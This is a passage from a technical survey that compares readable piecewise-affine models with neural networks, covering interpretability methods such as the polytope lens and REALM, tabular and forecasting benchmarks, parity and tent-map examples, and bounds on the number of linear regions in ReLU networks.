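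Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the method requires a great deal of computation for large networks and for many inputs. For image classifiers, they plotted only two-dimensional views of the regions.

### The polytope lens

In 2022, Sid Black, Lee Sharkey and colleagues at the AI safety company Conjecture proposed the "polytope lens", which treats polytopes as the basic units for understanding a network. Interpretability researchers usually study single neurons or directions (weighted combinations of neurons), but both often respond to several unrelated things. Black and colleagues argued that directions also leave out the effects of the nonlinear units, which polytopes capture. In experiments on image and language models, they found that they could use polytopes to identify parts of a network's internal space with a single meaning, and that polytope boundaries were denser where the meaning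 changed.

Critics later objected on AI safety forums that nobody can list the polytopes of a realistic network. The counts from AffineLens support this objection, since even a network with 64 units and five inputs can have two million polytopes.

This objection is strong against a complete list but weaker against studying groups of polytopes. In a network with one hidden layer, the formulas on either side of a boundary differ by the contribution of a single unit. In the two-unit example, crossing the line x₁ + x₂ = 4 changes the weights substantially, from (−1, −5) to (2, −2). In a network with hundreds of units, one unit usually matters much less, so many neighbouring regions have nearly the same formula. Merging them could give a short list, but the merged formulas would be approximate.

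### How far this applies to transformers

Most large language models are transformers, and a standard transformer has no exact affine pieces to extract. Three of its components are not piecewise-affine:

- **Activations.** Many transformers use smooth units such as GELU instead of ReLU. The slope of GELU is 0.50 at 0, 1.08 at 1 and 1.01 at 3, and it is not constant over any interval.
- **Attention.** An attention layer outputs a weighted average of vectors computed from the input. The weights also depend on the input, through products of two input-dependent vectors followed by a softmax. The output therefore contains products of inputs, which no affine map can reproduce.
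- **Normalisation.** Layer normalisation divides a vector by its own standard deviation, which changes with the input.

Batch normalisation, which is common in image networks, causes no such problem because it uses fixed averages after training, which makes it an affine map. Wei and colleagues' method can therefore handle it, along with convolutions, pooling and residual connections, but excludes activations that are not piecewise-affine. Barua and colleagues note that smooth activations cannot be split into exact affine pieces, and they leave vision transformers to future work.

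If a transformer's feedforward blocks use ReLU, each block is piecewise-affine in its own input, though the whole transformer generally is not. Freezing the attention weights, normalisation factors and activation slopes at their values for one input gives an affine map that matches the whole transformer at that input, but in general the map is not exact throughout any region around it. A short list of affine formulas for a transformer would therefore have to be an approximation.

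### How REALM merges the pieces

REALM (Cheng et al., September 2026) is an approximate method for networks that classify or predict from tables and images. It turns a trained network, the teacher, into a mixture of linear experts in three stages.

Distillation trains a student network with a single wide hidden layer to match the outputs of the original network, called the teacher. For regression, training minimises 0.7 times the squared difference from the teacher's output plus 0.3 times the squared difference from the recorded output. On tabular data, the teacher has hidden layers of 256 and 64 units, and the student has one layer of 256. The student's activation pattern is a list of 256 zeros and ones, which is shorter than the teacher's and easier to compare between inputs.

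**Clustering.** The algorithm groups similar patterns into K clusters, which Cheng and colleagues call regimes. Each regime k has a centre μₖ, with one number per unit. The distance Dₖ from a pattern to the centre is the average squared difference over all units, with extra weight on the units that are on. Regime k's share of the input is proportional to exp(−βDₖ).

Suppose the pattern over four units is (1, 1, 0, 0), and units that are on count double in the distance. The distance is 0.0275 to the first regime's centre, (0.9, 0.8, 0.1, 0), and 0.45 to the second's, (0.2, 0.9, 0.7, 0.1). The first regime's share is 0.60 with β = 1 and 0.99 with β = 10. β starts at 1 and rises gradually during training, up to 150 on tabular data, so that by the end most inputs belong almost entirely to one regime.

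With the shares fixed, the algorithm fits a linear expert for each regime and blends their outputs according to the shares. It also fits a linear gate, a logistic regression trained to predict the regime from the inputs. In the standard version, the student's activation pattern determines the regime, and the gate is used only to explain it.

Some regimes contain too few examples to determine a formula. For tabular data, the algorithm adds artificial examples near the regime's average and labels them with the teacher's outputs. On California Housing, it tops up any non-empty regime with fewer than 100 examples. Regimes there average 88 examples, so many of the formulas are fitted partly to the teacher's outputs rather than entirely to recorded house prices.

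REALM has two forerunners, MLM and SEE-Net, and the statistician Jia Li co-developed all three. MLM (mixture of linear models co-supervised by deep neural networks, 2022) groups the numerical outputs of each hidden layer and then combines the groupings across layers, so two inputs with the same activation pattern can get different formulas. This cannot happen in REALM. In SEE-Net (Seo and Li, *Explainable machine learning by SEE-Net*, 2024), a deep network guides a shallow one that is equivalent to a two-layer mixture of linear models. Seo and Li suggest that interpretable models do worse than deep networks more because of their training than their structure.

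### Results on tabular data

The table compares REALM with the teacher and a linear model. The linear model is lasso for the two regression tasks and logistic regression for Covertype, a forest classification task. Lower RMSE and higher AUC are better. "Gap closed" is how much of the difference between the linear model's score and the teacher's REALM makes up.

| | Bike Sharing (RMSE) | California Housing (RMSE) | Covertype (AUC) |
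|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 203.5 | 0.830 | 0.937 |
| REALM | 142.3 | 0.608 | 0.963 |
| Student network | 90.4 | 0.525 | 0.991 |
| Teacher network | 89.5 | 0.515 | 0.995 |
| Gap closed by REALM | 54% | 70% | 45% |
| Regimes | 50 | 150 | 30 |
| AUC of the linear gate | 0.988 | 0.738 | 1.000 |

The student is nearly as accurate as the teacher on all three datasets. Most of the loss in accuracy therefore comes from merging many activation patterns into each regime and giving each regime one formula, not from replacing a deep network with a shallow one.

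REALM scored best among the methods that Cheng and colleagues class as interpretable, but several of the others did suspiciously badly. On Bike Sharing, SEE-Net had an RMSE of 263 and both versions of MLM had more than 800, all worse than lasso. Cheng and colleagues' additive model was also worse than lasso on both regression tasks, although an additive model can represent any linear one. Its RMSE on California Housing was 1.050, whereas Xiong and colleagues' best additive model had 0.558, which is also better than REALM's 0.608.

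A linear model tree may do as well as REALM on the housing data with far fewer formulas. House values in this dataset have a standard deviation of about 1.15, so REALM's RMSE corresponds to an R² of about 0.72, using 150 regimes. Wang and colleagues trained a greedy linear model tree directly on the data and got an R² of 0.73 with at most 16 leaves. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different data splits, but it gives no sign that extracting the regimes from a network helped here.

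### Can a person read the result?

California Housing is also where REALM is hardest to interpret. The gate separates each regime from the others with an AUC of 0.738, where 0.5 is chance, so it is often a poor guide to why a house belongs to its regime. The actual rule depends on the student's 256 units and 150 centres with 256 numbers each, which is too much to follow by hand.

On Bike Sharing and Covertype, the gate reproduces the regimes almost perfectly, but the formulas are long. Despite a penalty on large weights, the expert for the largest regime uses all 54 inputs on Covertype and about 17 of 19 on Bike Sharing.

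Using fewer regimes would make the model easier to read and would not always make it less accurate. On Bike Sharing, the model had an average RMSE of 134.7 with ten regimes, lower than the 142.3 with the 50 regimes used in the main results. On California Housing, the error kept falling as the number of regimes grew, but it fell only slightly between 150 and 200.

More regimes can also make the choice of formula less stable. Cheng and colleagues studied an idealised model in which a linear gate picks the regime with the highest score. Their bound on whether noise will change the regime is informative only if the highest score leads by a margin proportional to √(2 ln(K − 1)), where K is the number of regimes. The square root is 2.1 for ten regimes and 3.2 for 150.

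To test whether the formulas contribute anything, Cheng and colleagues replaced each expert with a constant, either the average output in its regime or, for classification, the share of each class. Performance fell on all six datasets, including three image datasets. This is the right way to check whether the router does all the predicting, and REALM passes. The test shows that the regimes alone are not enough, but it does not support the stronger conclusion Cheng and colleagues draw, that the router isn't responsible for the model's predictive performance. The router also contributes, since choosing among several linear models is all that distinguishes them from a single one.

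In another test, they used the linear gate to select the regimes and refitted the experts. The largest loss on any dataset was 1.6%, and the results on Bike Sharing and California Housing improved slightly. This version doesn't need the student network on tabular data, so both the gate and the formulas are linear in named inputs.

The improvement on California Housing is surprising, because the gate reproduces the original regimes poorly. It suggests that a rough division of the data works as well on this dataset as the exact regimes taken from the network. Training an ordinary mixture with the same number of experts and no teacher would show how much the network contributes, but the experiments did not include one. The refitted version blends the experts according to the gate's probabilities, so an uncertain gate could spread a prediction over many formulas.

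### Formulas in learned features

On images, REALM came closer to its teacher, nearly matching it on MNIST. It outperformed SEE-Net's interpretable version on all three image datasets: MNIST, photographs of flowers, and CIFAR-10 (small photographs of animals and vehicles). On the flowers, the student had a higher AUC than the teacher, and REALM kept part of that gain. The linear gate recovered the regimes almost perfectly on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and had an AUC of 0.974 on the flowers.

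These formulas apply to learned features, however, not to pixels. During distillation, the student also learns a convolutional layer that computes the features from each image, and both the experts and the gate are linear in them. On MNIST, each of the 2,304 features is computed from a 5-by-5 patch at a known position, so a reader can at least trace a weight back to part of the digit. On CIFAR-10, each of the 384 features is the strongest response to one small filter anywhere in one colour channel, so its value measures how strongly a pattern appears but not where it appears.

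If the position of each filter's strongest response is fixed, a CIFAR-10 expert's score is still an affine function of the pixels. But each filter has hundreds of possible positions, and the function changes whenever any of the 384 strongest responses moves. The model has only 20 regimes in terms of the features, but in terms of the pixels it has far too many affine pieces to list, as the original network does.

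Even the formulas written in terms of features are long. The CIFAR-10 experts have 76,800 weights (20 regimes × 10 classes × 384 features), and the expert for the largest regime uses almost every feature. One entry in the gate shows that a stronger response from feature 31 favours regime 1 over regime 14. A reader can check that arithmetic but cannot tell what feature 31 represents, so the model fails Lipton's requirement that each input have a meaning of its own.

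Cheng and colleagues try to interpret the regimes using images. In sample images, the MNIST regimes appear to separate writing styles, such as upright and slanted, and some CIFAR-10 regimes appear to separate close-ups of dogs' heads from full-body shots. Maps of the most influential filters often follow the outline of a car or a frog, but some highlight the background instead. The researchers chose which regimes to display and did not test whether other people would describe them the same way.

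The pictures are also the kind of after-the-fact explanation that Rudin objects to. REALM's formulas can be read directly on tabular data because the inputs have names. On images, the formulas show how the model combines its features, but the features are as opaque as those of any other convolutional network. A proof about the formulas would apply to the pixels only if it also covered the layer that computes the features.

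## Where accuracy falls short of neural networks

Readable piecewise-affine models come closest to neural networks in accuracy on tables whose columns have plain meanings, such as age or temperature. They are far behind on images and text, and on time series the gap depends on which networks they are compared with. Much of the gap arises because a network learns features that it uses in many regions, while each piece of a readable model usually learns only from the examples in its own region.

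### How TabArena ranks models for tables

The main public comparison for tabular data is *TabArena*, a benchmark whose maintainers keep adding new models. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) reviewed 1,053 datasets from earlier studies and kept 51, 38 for classification and 13 for regression. Each dataset had to come from a real prediction task, suit a random split into training and test data, and have between 500 and 250,000 training examples. They rejected datasets generated from a formula, like those that favoured PARC.

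The tests are also more thorough than most. For a typical model, Erickson and colleagues tried the default settings and 200 random alternatives, and chose between them by cross-validation on the training data. They also tested an ensemble, a weighted average of versions with different settings. On small datasets they repeated the procedure for 30 splits of the data.

TabArena's main score is the Elo rating, which comes from chess. Every pair of models plays a match on each dataset, and the model with the lower error wins. If two models have ratings R₁ and R₂, the expected probability that the first one wins is

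1 / (1 + 10^((R₂ − R₁)/400)).

A lead of 100 points means winning 64% of matches, 200 points means 76%, and 400 points means 91%. A random forest with default settings has a rating of 1,000 by definition.

Elo counts wins and ignores margins, so a model that always loses narrowly gets the same rating as one that always loses badly. Ratings also shift when new models join, so only ratings from the same table are comparable. The foundation model TabPFN-3 had 1,677 points in May 2026 and 1,626 in October, although the model had not changed.

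### Current scores

*TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives the full leaderboard as of late October 2026, with 99 entries. The table below shows the foundation models with default settings and the other models after tuning and ensembling. "Gap to best" is how much lower the best entry's error was on each dataset, averaged over all 51 datasets. The error is 1 minus AUC for two classes, log loss (a penalty for confident wrong probabilities) for more than two, and RMSE for regression.

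| Model | Type | Elo | Gap to best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular | foundation model | 1,957 | 4.4% |
| TabPFN-3.5 | foundation model | 1,859 | 7.6% |
| TabPFN-3 | foundation model | 1,626 | 11.7% |
| RealMLP | neural network | 1,476 | 15.1% |
| TabM | neural network | 1,422 | 16.2% |
| LightGBM | boosted trees | 1,411 | 17.1% |
| CatBoost | boosted trees | 1,400 | 16.7% |
| XGBoost | boosted trees | 1,359 | 17.8% |
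| Explainable Boosting Machine | mostly additive | 1,254 | 20.6% |
| APLR | piecewise-linear terms | 1,185 | 22.3% |
| Random forest | averaged trees | 1,173 | 22.7% |
| Nearest neighbours | stored examples | 993 | 29.4% |
| Linear model | one affine map | 988 | 33.8% |

The Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM) adds up one curve per input and a few terms for pairs of inputs, so a person can plot every part of it. It is the most accurate readable model in the table. By the Elo formula, XGBoost would beat the EBM on about 65% of datasets, RealMLP would beat it on 78% and TabPFN-3 on 90%. RealMLP would beat the linear model on 94%.

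The differences in error are less pronounced. On a dataset where the best entry had an error of 0.100, the average gaps would correspond to errors of about 0.118 for RealMLP, 0.126 for EBM and 0.151 for the linear model. Whether the difference between RealMLP and EBM matters depends on the application.

APLR appears to be automatic piecewise linear regression, a boosting method that sums terms that are flat on one side of a threshold and sloped on the other. It is the closest relative of a linear model tree on the leaderboard, and it scored below EBM and all the boosted trees. Ensembled scores overstate how well the readable models would do in use, since a user who wants to inspect a model would rather have one version than an average of many. With tuning alone, EBM scored 1,220, APLR 1,144 and the linear model 949. These entries still average eight models trained on overlapping parts of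 the data, so a single readable model would probably score a little lower.

Linear model trees have no TabArena score. *Lost in Aggregation* (Tschalzev, Lüdtke and colleagues, 2026) lists the 27 models that TabArena covered in June 2026, and none is a linear model tree. The October leaderboard doesn't include M5, PILOT or RaFFLE either. The earlier comparison of PILOT with a lightly tuned XGBoost can't substitute for a score, because XGBoost's rating on TabArena rises from 1,209 with default settings to 1,359 after tuning and ensembling.

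### What the foundation models changed

A tabular foundation model learns how to predict from tables in general and then handles a new table without further training. One example is TabPFN-3, which Prior Labs released in May 2026 and describes in *TabPFN-3* (2026). It is a transformer pretrained only on synthetic tables generated from random networks of causes and effects. The user supplies the labelled rows of a real table and the rows that need predictions. The model turns each row into a list of learned features, compares the new rows with the labelled ones, and outputs all the predictions at once.

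In its developer's own tests on the 15 largest TabArena datasets, which have between 10,000 and 100,000 training examples, TabPFN-3 had a rating of 1,835. RealMLP had 1,645 and CatBoost 1,625, both after tuning and ensembling. Newer models have since overtaken TabPFN-3. In September, *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reported that TabPFN-3.5 and its slower "Thinking" version held the top two places on the full benchmark, but by late October Kumo-Tabular and LimiX-2 were ahead of TabPFN-3.5. On 16 November the official leaderboard covered 59 models. *Seldon TFM family* (Angebault, Atienza and colleagues, 2026) reports that an updated LimiX-2 led with 1,998 points and that the paper's own model, Seldon, came fourth with 1,904. Some of TabArena's founders also helped develop TabPFN, but models from other organisations now hold the top places.

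EBM trails these models by much more than it trailed boosted trees. Kumo-Tabular would beat it on 98% of datasets. Claims that readable models match black boxes on tabular data are therefore out of date if they rest on tests against XGBoost or a small network, even if those tests were sound.

TabArena leaves out some common situations, such as predicting for next year or for a hospital that supplied no training data. *Beyond IID* (2026) introduced BeyondArena to cover them, with 142 datasets and, at first, 11 models. The foundation models of the time did best on small datasets and random splits. Tuned trees and conventional networks did better when the test data came from new groups or the training data had more than 100,000 rows. Newer foundation models have since taken the lead overall.

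BeyondArena also shows that a single affine map comes closer to a random forest on classification than on regression. The linear model has a rating of 949 on the 98 classification datasets, against 962 for the random forest, and 793 on the 44 regression datasets, against 924. (BeyondArena sets XGBoost with default settings at 1,000, so these ratings are not comparable with TabArena's.) One possible reason is that a classifier can do well by ranking cases in the right order, while a regression model has to match the actual values and therefore capture any curvature in the relationship.

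### Which models are needed for the best accuracy

A model that is excellent on a few datasets can still have a poor average rank. Tschalzev and colleagues showed this by adding hypothetical models to the TabArena results. A model that came sixth on every dataset would top the Elo table, but one that came first on slightly more than half of the datasets and last on the rest would not even reach the top ten. This matters for piecewise-affine models because their accuracy depends heavily on whether the data follow a few linear formulas.

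They therefore asked which models a user would need to get the best accuracy on every dataset. For each dataset, they took the model with the lowest average error and used a statistical test to compare it with every other model, split by split. If the best model was significantly better than all the others, they called it irreplaceable on that dataset.

Nine of the 27 models were irreplaceable on at least one dataset. The foundation model TabICLv2 was irreplaceable on nine datasets. CatBoost was the only older model that was irreplaceable, on three datasets. The linear model, nearest neighbours and EBM were not irreplaceable on any. RealMLP wasn't either. Its rating is high because it rarely does badly, but it is almost never the best model.

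A model may be good enough without being irreplaceable. On nine datasets, no newer model improved on the older ones, but the older ones included forests and boosted trees, so this doesn't prove that a readable model would have been enough. The linear model seems to do very well occasionally. Its average rank in the October table was 80 out of 99, far worse than the 62.5 of LightGBM with default settings. But its harmonic mean rank, which gives extra weight to top results, was slightly better, at 52.9 compared with 55.3.

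Researchers cannot yet reliably predict which datasets these are. Herre, Tschalzev and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Tabular Foundation Model Differences Through Meta-Features*, tested hundreds of dataset properties to see whether any predicted if networks or trees would do better on a TabArena dataset. The properties included the number of rows, the share of categorical columns and how strongly the columns are related. After correcting for the number of tests, they found no property with a reliable link to the result. Predictions based on the properties were no better than always picking the family that wins more often. Fifty-one datasets are few for such a search, and the study did not compare readable models with black boxes. For now, the only dependable way to find out whether a readable model is accurate enough is to train it and a strong black box on the same data and compare them.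 Rudin's rule against unnecessary black boxes requires the same comparison.

### Time series

Linear models have done better against neural networks in forecasting than on tabular data. In the tests by Ismail and colleagues, a single linear model usually beat the best network. Ailing Zeng and colleagues had already found in 2022 that forecasters with one linear layer beat several specialised Transformers on nine standard datasets. Later networks outperformed the linear forecasters on many of these datasets, partly by taking short segments of a series as inputs instead of single readings.

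The strongest competitors now are pretrained forecasters, which learn from many series and can forecast a new one without further training. Prior Labs compared several of them on fev-bench, a collection of 100 forecasting tasks. The skill score in the table is the reduction in error relative to Seasonal Naive, which repeats the value from the previous season, such as the same hour yesterday. The win rate is the share of comparisons with other models that a forecaster won.

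| Forecaster | Skill | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 (pretrained) | 35.5% | 86.9% |
| TabPFN-TS-3 (pretrained) | 30.6% | 69.8% |
| TimesFM-2.5 (pretrained) | 30.2% | 74.9% |
| Ensemble of statistical models | 15.7% | 46.7% |
| Seasonal Naive | 0% | 20.0% |

These results don't include a plain linear forecaster. The statistical ensemble is the nearest substitute, because classical forecasting models such as ARIMA mostly compute weighted sums of past values and past errors. Chronos-2's error was about 23% lower than the ensemble's, but the ensemble failed to run on 11 tasks, which may have lowered its score. The benchmark's organisers found no overlap between Chronos-2's training data and the test data, though some other pretrained forecasters had seen part of the test data during training.

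The two sets of results probably differ because both the data and the networks were different. Ismail and colleagues used long, regular series, which provide plenty of examples for fitting a linear formula. A pretrained forecaster has its greatest advantage on short or irregular series, where it can use patterns learned from other data. A linear forecaster is therefore a sensible choice for a long record such as hourly electricity use. However, there is no good evidence that linear forecasters match the best pretrained ones across a broad range of tasks.

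### Images and language

No readable piecewise-affine model that works directly on pixels appears to come close to current networks in accuracy. A convolutional network with ReLU units is itself piecewise-affine in the pixels, but it isn't readable. REALM nearly matched its teacher on handwritten digits, but its formulas apply to learned features rather than pixels.

On CIFAR-10, a linear classifier that uses raw pixels gets just under 40% of the test images right, while the best networks exceed 99%. In 2011, Adam Coates and colleagues showed that much of this gap comes from the inputs rather than the classifier. They grouped small image patches into 4,000 clusters, measured how closely each part of an image resembled each cluster's typical patch, and gave these measurements to a linear classifier, which got almost 80% of the test images right.

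Models that fit a separate affine function in each region work poorly on raw pixels, because what a pixel represents depends on where the object is in the image. If a cat moves a few pixels to the left, nearly every input changes, and the weights that recognised it before no longer work. Dividing the images into regions doesn't solve this, because the model still has to learn the cat again at each position in every region. A convolutional network applies the same small filters across the whole image, so what it learns about ears in one corner also applies in the others.

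For text, the accuracy gap depends on the task. On a standard collection of IMDb film reviews, a linear classifier that uses counts of words and word pairs can tell positive reviews from negative ones about 91% of the time, while large pretrained networks reach about 96%. The linear model has one weight per word or word pair, so a person can look up why it called a review negative. For many classification tasks, that may justify the lower accuracy.

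No readable piecewise-affine model comes close to a language model at writing text or answering questions. Suppose a model had to predict the next word from the previous 1,000 words, with a vocabulary of 50,000. If each input recorded whether a particular word was in a particular position, there would be 50 million inputs, and a single affine map that scored every possible next word would need 2.5 trillion weights. Even then, the map would have to learn the word "bank" separately for each of the 1,000 positions, and "bank" in a given position would change the scores in the same way whether the text was about rivers or money.

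### Why shared features help

Bengio, Delalleau and Simard (2010) argue in *Decision Trees Do Not Generalize to New Variations* that a decision tree divides the input space into separate regions and needs at least one training example in each region to predict sensibly there. If the true function changes in more ways than the training data cover, the tree has no basis for its predictions in the regions without examples. This adds to the curse of dimensionality, since even a function with a very simple description can need an enormous number of leaves.

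Suppose the output is |x₁| + |x₂| + … + |x₂₀|, with each input between −1 and 1. This function is piecewise-affine. Its slope in each input is −1 when the input is negative and 1 when it is positive, so each combination of signs has its own affine map. A tree that splits the inputs at zero needs 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 leaves, and with 10,000 training examples, more than 99% of them would be empty.

A ReLU network can compute the same function with 40 units, because |x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x). All 10,000 examples help train the two units for x₁, whatever the signs of the other inputs. The network can therefore be accurate for combinations of signs that never appeared in its training data. Bengio and colleagues call this a distributed representation, in which each unit splits the whole space and the splits combine to form the regions.

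Other models can share parts across regions too. EBM and APLR would also learn this function easily, because they add up terms that apply across the whole range of the data. In a forest, each leaf of each tree contributes to many of the forest's regions, which is why Bengio and colleagues recommend forests or deeper models over single trees. Networks can also learn which combinations of inputs to share, whereas EBM is limited to terms with one or two inputs.

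The nearest-neighbour methods on TabArena give a rough idea of how much learned features help. Ordinary nearest neighbours, which measures distance between the raw inputs, has a rating of 993. ModernNCA also predicts from similar training examples, but it trains a network to compute the features it compares. Its rating is 1,367, which corresponds to winning about 90% of matches against the ordinary method. TabPFN-3 predicts classes in a similar way, by averaging the labels of the training rows, with more weight on rows whose learned features resemble those of the new case. The three methods also differ in other ways, so learned features may not account for the whole gap in ratings.

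### The parity example

Parity is the standard example of a function that separate regions represent badly. For 20 inputs that are each 0 or 1, parity is 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and 0 otherwise.

A tree that tests one input at a time and has an affine map in each leaf can compute the parity of binary inputs only if every path tests at least all the inputs but one. If one input x remains untested, the parity is either x or 1 − x, and both are affine. If two remain untested, the parity is 0, 1, 1 and 0, or the reverse, for the inputs (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1). No affine map can produce these values, because an affine map always gives the same total for (0, 0) and (1, 1) as for (0, 1) and (1, 0), and here one total is 0 and the other is 2.

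Every path must therefore test at least 19 inputs, so each leaf covers at most two of the 2²⁰ possible input combinations and the tree needs 2¹⁹ = 524,288 leaves. To determine every leaf's formula, the training data would have to include both of its combinations, and therefore all 1,048,576 across the tree. For combinations far from any in the training data, the tree's predictions would be no better than guesses.

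A network can use the fact that parity depends only on the sum of the inputs, s = x₁ + x₂ + … + x₂₀. As s goes from 0 to 20, the output zigzags between 0 and 1. One hidden layer with 20 ReLU units can produce this zigzag:

max(0, s) − 2·max(0, s − 1) + 2·max(0, s − 2) − … − 2·max(0, s − 19).

The first unit makes the output rise from 0 to 1, and each later unit reverses the slope at the next whole number. For s = 3, the formula gives 3 − 2·2 + 2·1 = 1, which is correct because 3 is odd.

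This looks like a decisive advantage for the network, but a readable model can use the same fact. If it splits on the sum, it needs only 11 affine pieces:

| Sum of the inputs | Affine map |
|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | s |
| 2 or 3 | s − 2 |
| 4 or 5 | s − 4 |
| … | … |
| 18 or 19 | s − 18 |
| 20 | s − 20 |

The table has fewer pieces than the zigzag has segments because its output can jump between pieces, unlike a ReLU network's. The table also needs very little data. The sum lies between 4 and 16 for 99.7% of possible inputs, and 1,000 random examples would very likely include every sum in that range. The same examples would cover less than 0.1% of the inputs that the first tree needs in its training data.

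The choice of split variable thus determines whether the model needs half a million pieces or 11. It also affects how easy the pieces are to find. As in the earlier example with three inputs, a greedy tree that splits on single inputs can't reduce the error with its first split. With the sum as an extra column, one split on it between 9 and 10 reduces the squared error by about 9%, so a greedy tree could at least get started. An oblique tree could form the sum itself, but it would have to find 20 equal weights. Roselli and Frank saw part of this benefit when they used oblique splits on their parity dataset.

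Being able to represent parity doesn't guarantee that a network will learn it either. Angebault and colleagues tested ten foundation models on the parity of eight binary inputs, with 5% of the labels flipped. Each model had about 1,600 labelled rows, or roughly six for each of the 256 possible inputs. A lookup table that took the majority label for each input would do well. Three of the models, including both tested versions of Seldon, reached 95.4%, the best possible accuracy. A fourth reached 93.8%. Kumo-Tabular, which led the October leaderboard on real datasets, scored only 67.4%, and the other five scored between 50.8% and 63.3%, not far above guessing.

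Someone who knows a tabular dataset well can often add the column that makes a small model work, such as the debt-to-income ratio for a loan or the days since the last repair for a machine. With images, nobody knows how to write down the useful features by hand, so the model has to learn them.

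## Memory and computing cost

An accurate piecewise-affine model can still be too large to store or too slow to run. Storing every piece can take far more memory than storing a network's weights, but predictions can be faster because each one uses only one piece.

### How many numbers each model stores

Let d be the number of inputs, m the number of outputs and K the number of pieces. Each affine piece has m(d + 1) numbers, and the gate uses the rest of the memory. *Efficient Representation and Approximation of Model Predictive Control Laws via Deep Learning* (Karg and Lucia, 2018) gives the formulas below for a table of pieces and for a ReLU network. The other formulas come from counting in the same way.

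In the formulas, H is the number of distinct boundaries between regions, n is the number of training examples, and the network has L hidden layers of M units. The example uses 10 inputs, one output, 100 pieces, 300 boundaries, 10,000 training examples, and a network with two hidden layers of 32 units.

| Model | Numbers stored | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Table of pieces | Km(d + 1) + H(d + 1) | 4,400 |
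| Tree, ordinary splits | Km(d + 1) + 2(K − 1) | 1,298 |
| Tree, oblique splits | Km(d + 1) + (K − 1)(d + 1) | 2,189 |
| Prototypes with affine maps | Km(d + 1) + Kd | 2,100 |
| Local linear regression | n(d + m) | 110,000 |
| ReLU network | M(d + 1) + (L − 1)M(M + 1) + m(M + 1) | 1,441 |

The formulas leave out small overheads, such as the list of which boundaries enclose each region. An ordinary tree's gate takes the least memory, with two numbers per split. Local regression stores its training data instead of formulas, so its memory use grows with every new example.

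### One affine piece for an image

With many inputs and outputs, even one piece can be too large. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 inputs. An affine map from them to scores for 1,000 classes has about 150.5 million numbers. ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network for this task, has about 25.6 million parameters, so one dense piece takes roughly six times as much memory as the whole network.

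ResNet-50 is itself piecewise-affine, so it applies a map of this size to every image. It doesn't need to store the map because it computes the scores with small filters that it reuses across the image. A layer of 3-by-3 filters that turns 64 channels into 64 new ones has 36,864 weights, however large the image is.

A piece takes less memory if it is sparse or low-rank. A sparse piece stores only its non-zero weights and their positions, which takes about 2 million numbers at 1,000 non-zero weights per class. The weight matrix of a low-rank piece is a product UV, where V turns the pixels into r intermediate quantities and U turns those into class scores. This takes about r(d + m) numbers, or 7.6 million for r = 50. If all the pieces share the same V, each one adds only 51,000 numbers, so 100 pieces take 12.6 million, half as many as ResNet-50.

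Sparse pieces are also easier to read than dense ones. Low-rank pieces usually aren't easier to read, because each intermediate quantity is a weighted sum of all the pixels and has no clear meaning. Neither sparse nor low-rank pieces make the model accurate on images, since every piece still works on raw pixels. For a table with 20 inputs and one output, a dense piece has only 21 numbers, so the number of pieces matters much more than their size.

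### The tent map

A deep network can have far more pieces than parameters. The standard example is the tent map, which rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0:

T(x) = 2x for x between 0 and ½, and T(x) = 2 − 2x for x between ½ and 1.

Two ReLU units compute the tent map exactly on [0, 1], as 2·max(0, x) − 4·max(0, x − ½). Applying the map repeatedly to 0.3 gives 0.6, 0.8, 0.4, 0.8 and so on. The map stretches each half of the interval over the whole interval, so each further application doubles the number of linear pieces. Two applications give four pieces, three give eight, and 20 give 2²⁰ = 1,048,576.

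A network with 20 hidden layers of two units each can apply the map 20 times. By the formula above, it stores 2·2 + 19·2·3 + 3 = 121 numbers. A table needs a slope and a constant for each piece and a threshold between neighbouring pieces. That is about 3.1 million numbers, 26,000 times as many as the network stores.

In this case, the compact form is also the readable one. "Apply the tent map 20 times" describes the function completely, and a person could follow the steps by hand. An individual piece is much less informative because it covers less than a millionth of the interval.

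A network uses far fewer numbers than a table only when the function's pieces follow a pattern that the layers can reuse. A network with 121 parameters can therefore represent only a small fraction of the functions with a million pieces. If a function has a million unrelated slopes, a network needs about as many numbers as a table does.

### How many regions a network can have

Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014), in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, extended this idea to several inputs. Suppose a ReLU network has d inputs and L hidden layers with n₁, n₂, …, n_L units, and no layer has fewer than d units. They prove that, for a suitable choice of weights, the number of regions is at least

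(⌊n₁/d⌋ · ⌊n₂/d⌋ · … · ⌊n_{L−1}/d⌋)ᵈ × [C(n_L, 0) + C(n_L, 1) + … + C(n_L, d)].

Here ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down, and C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j items from n. The first factor comes from each layer before the last folding the input space onto itself, like a sheet of paper, so whatever later layers do applies to every folded copy. The second factor is the largest number of regions that the last layer's n_L boundaries can cut each copy into. For eight units and two inputs, it is 37, as in Jane Street's example.

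Karg and Lucia reprint this formula with C(L, j) in place of C(n_L, j), which appears to be a misprint. For a network with two inputs and one layer of ten units, their version gives 2 instead of the correct 56.

The bound shows how much depth can increase the number of regions. For some choice of weights, a network with two inputs, five hidden layers of ten units and one output has at least 25⁴ × 56 = 21,875,000 regions. This network has 481 parameters. A network with one hidden layer of 120 units has the same number of parameters but at most 7,261 regions.

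### How many regions trained networks have

Trained networks usually have far fewer regions than their architecture allows. Hanin and Rolnick (2019) prove in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* that a network with random weights has, on average, at most (TN)ᵈ/d! regions per unit of volume, where N is the number of units and T is a constant that depends on how the weights are drawn. Depth does not appear in this formula.

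They also trained networks on handwritten digits and counted the regions in two-dimensional slices through the space of images. Before training, a network with N units had about N²/2 regions per slice, and the number changed little during training. For 50 units this is about 1,250 regions, while five layers of ten units can reach 21.9 million in two dimensions. The counts stayed similar even when the networks had to memorise random data, where extra regions would have helped.

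Hanin and Rolnick explain that a unit creates many regions only if it switches on and off repeatedly as the input changes. This requires very large weights or careful coordination between layers, as in the tent map, and ordinary training rarely produces either.

Cohan, Rolnick and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Evolution of Linear Regions in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar pattern in control policies. They trained networks with 32 to 192 units to control four simulated robots, and counted how often the robot's state crossed from one region to another. They computed the crossings exactly by finding where each unit switches on or off along the straight line between consecutive recorded states.

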